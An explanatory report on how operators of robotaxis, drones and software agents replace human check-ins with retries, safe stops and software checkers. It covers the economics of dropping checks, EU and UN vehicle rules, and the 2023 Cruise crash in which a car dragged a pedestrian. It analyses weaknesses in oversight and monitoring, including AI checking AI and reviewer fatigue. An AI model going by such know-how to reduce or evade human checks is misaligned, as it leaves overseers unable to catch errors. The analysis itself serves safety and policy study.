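# How operators of autonomous agents remove human check-ins, and what this does to oversight

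## What a human check-in does, what it costs and what replaces it

A human check-in is a point where a machine or program that otherwise acts on its own asks a person for an answer or waits for one. Robotaxis, delivery drones, coding programs and customer-service chatbots all have check-ins, which delay the work and require companies to pay staff to respond. To reduce the delay and expense, companies let the machine try again, continue with reduced function, stop somewhere safe, return home, or ask other software instead of a person. Some of these substitutes lose very little, but others save the company money and leave the added risk with people outside it.

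On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car then checked in with a person in Novi, Michigan, by sending the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The person replied "No". The car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and hit nobody.

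Here, the car is the agent, meaning the machine or software that acts on its own. Waymo, which deploys and runs the cars, is the operator. The person in Novi is a remote assistant, someone who answers a vehicle's questions from a distance. An intervention point is a place in the agent's operation where a person can approve, correct or stop it, and a check-in is one use of such a point. In an escalation, the agent hands a case to a person because it cannot or should not settle the case alone. A fallback is what the agent does when it cannot continue as planned. For example, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), which answered Senator Edward Markey's questions to self-driving companies about their remote staff, if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

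Software agents have intervention points too. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that designers write in advance for particular actions from reviews that the controlling software requests on the spot, for instance because costs are mounting. Many of these agents still stop often. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% run at most ten steps before an intervention.

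### Four jobs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several origins. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the person authorised consequential acts, and in machine learning, the person supplied data for further training. A check-in can do any of these three jobs, and it can also establish who answers for the result.

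A human check-in can catch an error. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where the car may ask a remote assistant which lane the cones close. The assistant sees the camera feeds and a three-dimensional view of the scene, and can rewind. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously but respond when a car sends a request, so this kind of check-in can only correct mistakes the agent already has some doubt about.

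A human check-in can authorise an act. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, wrote in its reply to Markey that its remote assistants suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Such a proposal may be sound and still need a person's approval, because the company has reserved that decision for people.

Operators also learn from check-ins how their agents behave, because each question shows them a situation the agent struggled to handle alone. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product, and Waymo logs and audits every exchange between an assistant and a car. An operator whose agents stop asking has to find those situations some other way.

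The last job of a check-in is to establish who is responsible, by recording who approved the action. This is fair to that person only under certain conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several: overseers must know that they may override the system, have trained on cases where it is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and not suffer in their careers for overriding it when their employer measures throughput. Without these conditions, the person named in the record had little power over the outcome. Waymo says its car decides whether to use or reject a human assistant's advice, which also weakens the link between the assistant and the outcome.

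A check-in can fail at one of these jobs and still do another. In Austin, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, so the check-in didn't catch the error. But it left a record of the question's wording, the reply and where the reply came from, and federal investigators used all three.

### What a check-in costs

The most visible burden of a check-in is handling time, the seconds or minutes a person spends on the question. The operator also pays remote assistants to wait, because they have to be on shift before a question arrives. The agent sits idle until it gets an answer. A stopped robotaxi earns nothing, and a coding agent may wait an hour for a user who has gone to lunch. The customer also loses time, whether as a passenger in a stationary car or a shopper whose refund needs a signature.

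Paid waiting time explains much of the economics of large fleets. In an invented example, each car sends one question an hour, and each question takes a minute to answer. A hundred cars then produce 100 minutes of work an hour, enough for 1.7 people. But questions arrive at random, so the operator needs staff in reserve. A common rule of thumb in queueing theory sets this reserve in proportion to the square root of the workload. With a reserve of twice the square root, 100 cars need roughly four people on duty. Ten thousand cars need about 190, or fewer than two per hundred cars, so pooling more than halves the staff per car.

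However large the fleet grows, it will need at least 1.7 people per hundred cars unless the cars' questions become fewer or shorter. The calculation also assumes that cars send questions independently of one another. When one event stops many cars at once, the reserve of staff is far too small. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) addresses this problem, using robotaxi fleets as an example.

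Robotaxis compete with taxis, so operators have to lower the cost per car. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that employing one remote worker per vehicle would save an operator only the difference in wages from outsourcing. An early cost model by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez put remote safety oversight at $211,662 a year, among the largest costs of a robotaxi business, according to The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles the Challenging Economics of Autonomous Taxis*. In that model, economies of scale stopped at around ten cars, when the cost per mile was still well above that of a car with a driver.

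Operators' practices now differ greatly from those assumptions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it would adjust staffing accordingly. In *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, the Chinese company Pony.ai includes remote operations in its costs per vehicle and says a "streamlined remote-assistant-to-vehicle ratio" helped it break even.

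No public figure shows how often the cars request human help. Markey asked Waymo, Aurora and May Mobility for one, and all three replied without giving a number. May Mobility said this was because the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead.

How much human review an agent needs depends on how well it predicts its own errors, as well as on its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites READY, an evaluation that measures how much human oversight systems need. It compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

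### What takes the place of the person

The simplest replacement for a check-in is a retry, in which the agent repeats a failed step, usually after a short wait and up to a set number of times. This works well when the cause was temporary, such as a dropped connection or a busy server. It doesn't help when the agent's plan is wrong, and repeating a step that has already taken effect can cause harm, such as a second payment. Robotaxis do something similar when they keep reassessing the road after sending an assistant a question. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before the assistant answers.

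Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced function after a fault instead of failing outright. For example, a car with a weak sensor may drive more slowly. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, a field that got its name in the 1960s. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, May 1975) presents a mathematical model of computers that lose parts and keep working. It identifies four causes of crashes, including resource exhaustion, which happens when a system that survives by giving up components has none left to give up. Engineers of the period thought that air traffic control should keep running in reduced form after a fault, but that a nuclear reactor should stop because there may be no time for a more sophisticated response.

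In 1975, "graceful degradation" described how a system responds to a broken part, but the term has since widened to cover a missing human check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses it for an AI system that falls back on a conservative policy when nobody can affordably verify what it is doing.

A safe stop takes the reactor's approach. The vehicle brings itself to a stable, stopped state, which regulators call a minimal risk condition. No person has to answer before the car stops, but somebody usually has to deal with it afterwards. In Waymo's 2024 description, the stopped car may resume by itself, or roadside staff may have to retrieve it. The vehicle-safety engineer Koopman observes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that cars that stop because they cannot handle a situation safely will sometimes be stranded mid-journey and need a remote person to get them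 going. The check-in therefore moves to a later and calmer moment, which may improve safety, but the stopped car holds up the traffic behind it in the meantime.

For machines that have a base, the equivalent is to return to it. A drone that cannot complete its delivery flies back to its launch site or to a set landing place, where the operator already has staff. The customer does not get the parcel. The drone must also keep enough charge for the trip back, which limits how far out it can work, and the airspace on the return route must be safe without anyone checking it first.

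The remaining replacement is a second piece of software, often a classifier, that judges each proposed action in the human's place and allows or blocks it. It is inexpensive to run and does not get bored. It can catch errors and formally authorise actions, but no person has then approved them. Catalini and colleagues warn of false confidence when AI checks AI, because models with similar architectures tend to have the same blind spots. A checker with an architecture similar to the agent's is therefore prone to miss the agent's errors.

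### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to keep a check-in is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the share of harmful actions that the person catches, and c the cost of asking. A check then prevents an expected loss of q × d × L. It is worth its cost to everyone taken together when

q × d × L > c.

The operator does not bear the whole loss. Let s be the share that falls on it through lawsuits, repairs, fines and lost customers. An operator that looks only to its own accounts keeps the check when

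s × q × d × L > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $50,000, the person checking catches a fifth of harmful actions, and each check costs 50 cents. Each check then prevents an average of $1.00 in losses, twice what it costs. If the operator bears only 40% of losses, each check saves it 40 cents, which is less than the check costs, so the operator drops it.

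Over a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the person checking them would have caught 20. Removing the check saves the operator $500,000 and adds $400,000 to its losses, for a net gain of $100,000, but it costs everyone else $600,000. This can happen even if no one at the company is careless or mistaken.

The same figures can also justify removing the check if the catch rate is low. With these values of q, L and c, the check prevents more loss than it costs only if the person catches more than 10% of harmful actions. At a catch rate of 2%, it prevents ten cents of loss for every 50 cents spent, so even an operator that bears all of the harm should not pay for it. Between 10% and 25%, the public would want the check but this operator would not. Much of the dispute about removing check-ins is therefore about the size of d, the catch rate, and measurements of it are scarce.

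The rule covers only the errors a check catches. An operator may still learn something from a check that catches almost none, although reviewing sampled logs would probably be an easier way to learn it. The check may also make someone responsible for the outcome, which gives a company a motive to keep a useless check, since it can blame that person when things go wrong.

The operator also does not always bear c, the burden of a check-in. When a coding agent interrupts its user, the user supplies the attention and the company that sells the agent bears almost none of it, so the company can easily have the agent ask too much. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that frequent or hurried approval requests reduce the efficiency gained by delegating and can make the reviews worse.

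The share s matters in practice. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reported that in early 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, until a police officer got into the car and moved it. The ambulance crew lost time and the city supplied the officer. Waymo bears neither burden unless a court, a regulator or public anger forces it to.

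Catalini and colleagues build this into a model of the whole firm. Their "priced liability wedge", which corresponds to s, measures how far unverified risk affects a company's profits. The firm picks the verification budget that minimises the sum of its spending on checks and the share of harm from unchecked agents that affects its profits. As the wedge approaches zero, the budget falls to the minimum feasible level. The budget also shrinks when agents behave better, just as a lower q reduces checking in the simple rule.

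In their model, deploying more agents increases the incentive to verify because total exposure grows, whereas fleet size has no effect in the rule above. The results differ because the checks are of different kinds. A company pays for a monitoring system largely once and it covers every agent, so it becomes better value as the fleet grows, while each question to a person costs another 50 cents however many agents there are. Growth thus favours spending on software and audits over answering individual questions, even at a company that takes safety seriously.

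*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) does similar accounting for a whole case, such as a purchase order that passes through many decisions. It adds up a low cost for each decision the agent makes alone, a higher cost for each one it escalates, and a penalty for each error it makes unsupervised. The result depends on how large the penalty is. If an operator leaves other people's losses out of the penalty, the agent will get more freedom than if they were included.

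Private and total loss can also differ inside the company. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how carefully to check an AI's output. Its "verification surplus" has nearly the same form as the rule: the AI's chance of error, times the chance of detecting it, times the stakes, minus the cost of checking. In the model, detecting an error helps only if the worker can then do the task properly, and redoing the task also has a cost. In the paper's illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is 14 units for the worker and 26 for the institution, so the worker checks less than the institution would like. A worker who is only slightly worse at spotting errors may rationally stop checking altogether.

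The operator therefore has to pay for d, which becomes more expensive as agents improve. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to keep them making an effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, because a reviewer who approves everything is almost always right. Under pay schemes linear in accuracy, the minimum pay rises in inverse proportion to the error rate. If q falls tenfold in the example above, the check prevents ten cents of loss instead of a dollar, while the minimum pay for the same attention rises tenfold. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises earlier work on this paradox by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In that work, a rational manager may give up on the reviewer and accept occasional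 failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people attentive.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the operator plant errors with known answers in a small share of the tasks and pay a bonus for each one caught. The reviewer's effort then depends on the size of the bonus and the frequency of planted errors, rather than on how often the AI itself fails. A robotaxi company could likewise mix recorded scenes into its assistants' queue. The method assumes that reviewers cannot tell planted cases from real ones, and it adds to c. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without a reward for checking default to accepting the AI's advice even when their own judgement would do better. Bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement adds most improved the joint human-AI results, but they also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

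Finally, d depends on how many questions the person has already answered. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The simulation gave a penalty of 1 point for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. With a reviewer who stayed reliable for 25 reviews, sending every action to the person let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were sent, even though the penalties seem to favour asking about everything. This pattern follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, not from observing people. If real reviewers tire in a similar way, each pointless question makes the next useful one less likely to get a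 proper answer, and an operator can make its agents safer by having them ask less often.

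## Rules that let a vehicle stop itself instead of asking a driver

When an automated car meets something it cannot handle, either a person takes over or the car stops itself. Early rules relied on the driver to take over, with the car stopping itself only if the driver did not respond. Newer rules accept stopping as the car's ordinary fallback and let manufacturers decide whether a person is involved at all.

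The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, in which SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person in the vehicle has to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system performs the fallback itself and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, so nobody inside has to be ready to take over, and the vehicle may be empty. Standardland's *fallback*, an entry in an online glossary of standards terms, defines the word to cover both a person who takes over and a system that stops the vehicle. In that definition, fallback is triggered when a failure affects the driving or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions its maker designed it for.

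The step from Level 3 to Level 4 saves operators wages, because each Level 3 vehicle needs its own attentive person, while one person can serve many Level 4 vehicles. J3016 classifies systems but imposes no duties on anyone, so regulators had to work out what a vehicle must do before, during and after a stop.

### Ten seconds for the driver to answer

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. The first version, from 2020, allowed it at up to 60 km/h. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes. Under the 2020 text, a handover goes as follows:

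1. The car asks the driver to take over. If it can foresee the problem, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before getting there. Otherwise it asks as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver.
3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more insistent and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
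4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
5. The car slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), roughly half of what a car can manage in an emergency on a dry road.
6. Once stationary, the car does not move off again without manual input.

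At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in the ten seconds after it signals for help and another 35 metres while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the distances are 361 and 163 metres, so the car may travel about half a kilometre before it stops.

The car still asks the driver to take over first, and stops itself if the driver doesn't respond, for example because they are asleep or absorbed in a film. Otherwise, it would have to keep driving in a situation it had already asked the driver to handle. The driver also has to restart the car, so a person looks at the situation before it moves again. The weakness is that, under the 2020 text, the car stops in a motorway lane.

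### What the European Union lets a remote person do

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that need no driver. It sets the conditions for official certification of a vehicle design (type-approval) for three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, carrying them along a set route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

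The regulation defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle" that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the word "minimal", the stop only has to reduce the risk, so a car stopped in a tunnel can meet the definition if driving on would have been more dangerous. The definition also covers only crashes, so a stopped car that blocks a fire engine can meet it too.

The vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving. It must alert a remote person if the manufacturer's design includes one, but it does not have to ask anyone before it acts. As in Regulation 157, the vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except in severe failures. It must stop in the "safest possible place", taking account of traffic and road layout, and signal its intention to passengers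 and other road users.

After a collision, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. These aims can conflict, as they did when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a crash in October 2023.

The regulation calls the remote person a "remote intervention operator" and gives a short list of what this person may do, provided it is safe:

- ask the vehicle to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre
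- confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while it is standing still
- after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask the stationary vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace
- switch the driving system on or off, or restart it
- change the route or the stopping points
- help passengers in certain situations

A remote assistant is not allowed to drive the vehicle. Even when the vehicle moves out of the way at 6 km/h, its own system steers, brakes and detects obstacles. The assistant can therefore authorise an unusual manoeuvre, such as passing a badly parked lorry, only after the vehicle has stopped. While it is moving, the assistant can change its destination, switch the system off or have it stop, but cannot control how it handles the next junction. This protects the vehicle from hasty instructions sent over a slow connection, but it also means the assistant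 cannot correct a driving mistake already under way except by ending the trip.

Annex II of the regulation lets a stopped vehicle drive on only after confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone. This confirmation can come from the system's self-checks, from a person on board or at a distance, or from both. A manufacturer can therefore design a vehicle that stops, checks itself and drives on without human involvement. The same options apply after a collision, when the confirmation must show that the vehicle is safe to operate.

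Self-checks can establish that a camera works again or that heavy rain has ended. They are less suitable when a vehicle has stopped because it misread a scene, since the software that made the error may also determine when the problem is over. A person who looks at the pictures is more likely to notice the error, though the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin shows that people misjudge scenes too.

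The regulation weakens the human check more than it weakens the record of what happened. The driving system must log each request to the remote person, each input from that person, the start of each minimal risk manoeuvre and the moment the vehicle stops. Each entry includes the position, the time to within a second and, where appropriate, the reason, so an investigator can reconstruct who or what released the vehicle. The vehicle must also give passengers a way to request a stop.

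The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, added an annex on automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h. It did not change the definition of the minimal risk condition, the list of remote tasks or the release rule. A car that is parking itself must go straight to a minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage to itself. If it only appears to have left its permitted area, for instance because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once it has confirmed its position. This retry avoids blocking the car park unnecessarily. The annex also allows a car to leave its minimal risk condition when a driver switches it to manual and drives it away.

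Valet parking is probably the best setting for a safe stop. Traffic is slow, the passengers have often already got out, and other drivers in a car park expect to see stationary cars.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. They have largely the same technical content but different legal effects.

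The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, after a vote in favour each party starts its own national process to adopt some or all of the text. A party that finds it cannot do so tells WP.29 why. Before the June vote, the law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States "almost certainly" would not write the text into its own regulations.

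Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted, and enter into force on the day of adoption, unless more than one fifth of the countries that were parties on that date object by 30 January 2027. Regulation 185 was thus not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the new rules would probably be in force in about a month.

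*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that both texts distinguish systems by whether they rely on a person. An ADSF-1 feature needs a "fallback user", who takes over when the system sends a request. The feature must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, and it must stop the vehicle by itself if nobody is available or the person does not respond. An ADSF-2 feature works without a fallback user. The division resembles the one between Levels 3 and 4.

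The 2026 texts also rename the stopped state, from "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition". Drafters were still replacing the old wording in May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that summarises UN working papers on vehicle rules, describes a proposal to change "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of Regulation 185. "Mitigated" is more accurate because it implies only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. A car with a failed sensor can seldom establish that no available state would be safer, which is what "minimal" implies.

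Regulation 157 specifies waiting times in seconds, but the 2026 rules mostly avoid such figures. Sidley noted that the draft of the Global Technical Regulation set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs did add one number, the familiar 4 m/s², to an annex table.

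A fixed ten-second wait suits a driver on a motorway but is meaningless for an empty delivery van, whereas a rule without numbers can cover both. But such a rule also leaves open some matters that Regulation 157 had settled. In autumn 2026, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. The proposers want warnings to grow stronger if the fallback user does not react. They also want an ADSF-1 vehicle to stop by itself, instead of asking the user to take over, when there is too little time for a safe handover, because an unprepared person may be unable to take back control safely.

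The 2026 rules determine when a vehicle has to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Examples range from stopping in the lane to using the shoulder, leaving the motorway or finding the nearest parking space. All of these can count as success, although they are very different outcomes for a driver coming up behind.

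In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed requiring both types of system to aim for a safe location, while obeying traffic rules, after they leave their operational design domain. Whether the two types should otherwise stop differently is unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts dropped a draft explanation of the differences in April 2026 because the drafting group had not fully explored them.

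### Unsafe stops that nobody has to report

The lack of a prescribed end state affects what regulators learn after a vehicle stops. In April 2026, SAE commented in *ADS* (2026) on the duty to report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. It noted that the regulation does not require a report when the vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place, or when it reaches the condition but conflicts occur during it. The regulation also does not define an unsafe place.

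A vehicle that regularly stops just beyond a blind bend would produce no reports under this heading, since each stop succeeds. This matters more under these rules than under Regulation 157, because regulators who replace detailed tests with in-service monitoring depend on reports to find out whether the stops are safe.

The other gap concerns remote functions. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to them in the draft of Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The draft defined only remote termination, in which somebody disables an automated driving feature from afar, and not remote assistance, remote monitoring or remote intervention. Two manufacturers could therefore both rely on "remote assistance" in their safety cases, one meaning a person who suggests a route and the other a person who approves each unusual manoeuvre.

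The final drafting round seems to have left both gaps open. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, which covers the changes up to June 2026, mainly lists corrections to numbering and brackets, plus amendments to the fallback requirements and data recording. It doesn't mention a duty to report unsafe stops or a definition of remote support.

In a July working paper, experts working on the guidance removed a passage about where a vehicle stops. They agreed to revisit, in the next phase, cases where the stop location may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved on. In an October working paper, the United Kingdom proposed dividing remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and agreeing on definitions. It also raised the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not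 arrive. The group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

### Where standing still is dangerous

There is a good case for having the vehicle stop before a human decides what to do. A driver who has ten seconds to look up and understand a motorway scene may well choose badly, whereas a remote assistant can take a minute to assess a stationary car. The car can also stop when the connection fails or every assistant is busy. But stopping provides the extra time only if the car can wait safely where it is.

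The risk of a stop has two parts. Let m be the risk of the manoeuvre itself, h the risk for each minute that the vehicle then stands in that place, and T the number of minutes until it moves away. The total is approximately

m + h × T.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manoeuvre carries a one-in-a-million risk of an injury, and that each minute the car then stands at a quiet kerb adds one in ten million. After 20 minutes the total is three in a million, so it hardly matters when somebody attends to the car. If the car stops in a motorway lane instead, suppose each minute adds one in 10,000. The total is then about two in 10,000 after two minutes and about two in 1,000 after 20, so nearly all of the risk depends on how quickly somebody moves the car.

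An operator that cuts its remote staff because its cars can stop by themselves makes some of those stops more dangerous, since the cars stay stopped for longer. Much of the added risk falls on people in other vehicles. Annex II of the EU regulation sets no time limit for answering or moving a stopped vehicle. Some laws, including those of Germany, California and China, partly address this by requiring a person to be available.

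The industry recognised early that stopping in a live lane is a problem. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) ranks the options. After some failures, a vehicle with redundant parts can still finish its trip, perhaps more slowly or only on certain roads. If it cannot, it should park. Stopping in its path comes last, but after certain failures it may be the only option. An operator can make this outcome rarer by paying for a second set of brakes, sensors or computers. These allow graceful degradation, in which a damaged vehicle can still reach the shoulder, where stopping is acceptable.

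Regulators judge the danger of stopping in a live lane as part of overall risk. The EU regulation treats risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. Manually driven vehicles also break down in live lanes, and a manufacturer can meet the standard despite a few bad stops if its vehicles otherwise crash less often. This is a sensible way to judge a whole fleet, but it gives an operator little reason to shorten a particular stop once the fleet's average risk is low enough.

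A rail crossing is harder because the danger arrives suddenly. A car stopped on the track is safe until a train comes, and the train cannot steer or stop in a short distance. A car that detects a fault at 50 km/h, 22 metres before the first rail, and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop, so it comes to rest with its front end over the track. The requirement to find the safest possible place clearly rules this out, so the car should brake harder or roll on until it is clear. It can do so only if it can locate the crossing and still drive. A fault in positioning or vision may both trigger the stop and prevent the car from locating the crossing.

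If the car stops on the track, a remote assistant has very little time. US rules require the signals at a crossing to give at least 20 seconds' warning of a train. At the EU's limit of 6 km/h, a car takes nine seconds to move 15 metres, about enough to clear two tracks. That leaves 11 seconds for the alert to reach the assistant, the assistant to understand the pictures and the reply to reach the car. Unless somebody is already watching, a decision made after the car has stopped is too late. The check therefore has to come before the car drives on to the rails, either from a person or from software that enters only when the far side is clear.

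A stationary car at an emergency scene may be in no danger itself but still delay people who are trying to save lives. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the shooting in Austin. Koopman's point about stranded cars applies especially here, because an ambulance crew cannot wait in a queue for a remote assistant. The queue is also likely to be longest when one event stops many cars at once, as a power cut did to Waymo's fleet in San Francisco.

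Regulators have responded by restoring a role for people. The EU regulation requires vehicles to interact safely with police and emergency workers, and its 6 km/h provision lets a remote assistant clear the road. Draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, says vehicles should have strategies for detecting and obeying instructions from these officials, such as to pull over or move out of the way. An ADSF-1 vehicle may hand control to its fallback user. Manufacturers may also rely on remote intervention or on letting the official drive the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which covers a later version, adds that switching off the automated system for this purpose is an appropriate response.

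An official on the spot can see the whole scene and knows which way the ambulance has to go, so this may often be the quickest solution, though the city again supplies the labour.

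## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that caused harm

Pulling over after a crash reduces risk only if the car's software has correctly located the people around it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Nobody had approved this move, and the car's design did not require anyone to.

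Most of what is known comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and published (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Both relied heavily on material from Cruise, which blacked out parts of Exponent's text as confidential. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, and that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

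### Nine seconds

Exponent timed events from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right. |
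| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a fault response. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to brake at the instant she landed in its lane, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that the car had earlier warning. Its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility.

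The second movement is less disputed. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the software chose to pull over

After a crash, Cruise's collision detection subsystem determined the car's response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which contains Cruise's own description of the defect, the car pulled out of traffic in many cases and stayed where it was in others, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed.

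According to Exponent, the subsystem sorted whatever the car had hit into large objects, such as motor vehicles, and everything else, which it treated as vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. It then placed the impact at the front, rear, left or right, estimated the severity and selected a manoeuvre. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The subsystem instead registered a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, and ordered an "outermost lane stop", meaning a pullover to the edge of the road. Cruise withheld the tables that show the other combinations.

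The subsystem used tracking data recorded just before the impact to work out where on the car it occurred. At that moment the pedestrian was so low and so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

A second error, in the car's map, contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even to pull over. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the spot where the car was standing. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would apparently have stayed still.

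Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software worked as Cruise had designed it, but used an incorrect description of the scene. Backup hardware would not have prevented this, because a second computer working from the same data would also have pulled over. Such hardware helps a car reach the shoulder when a sensor or computer breaks.

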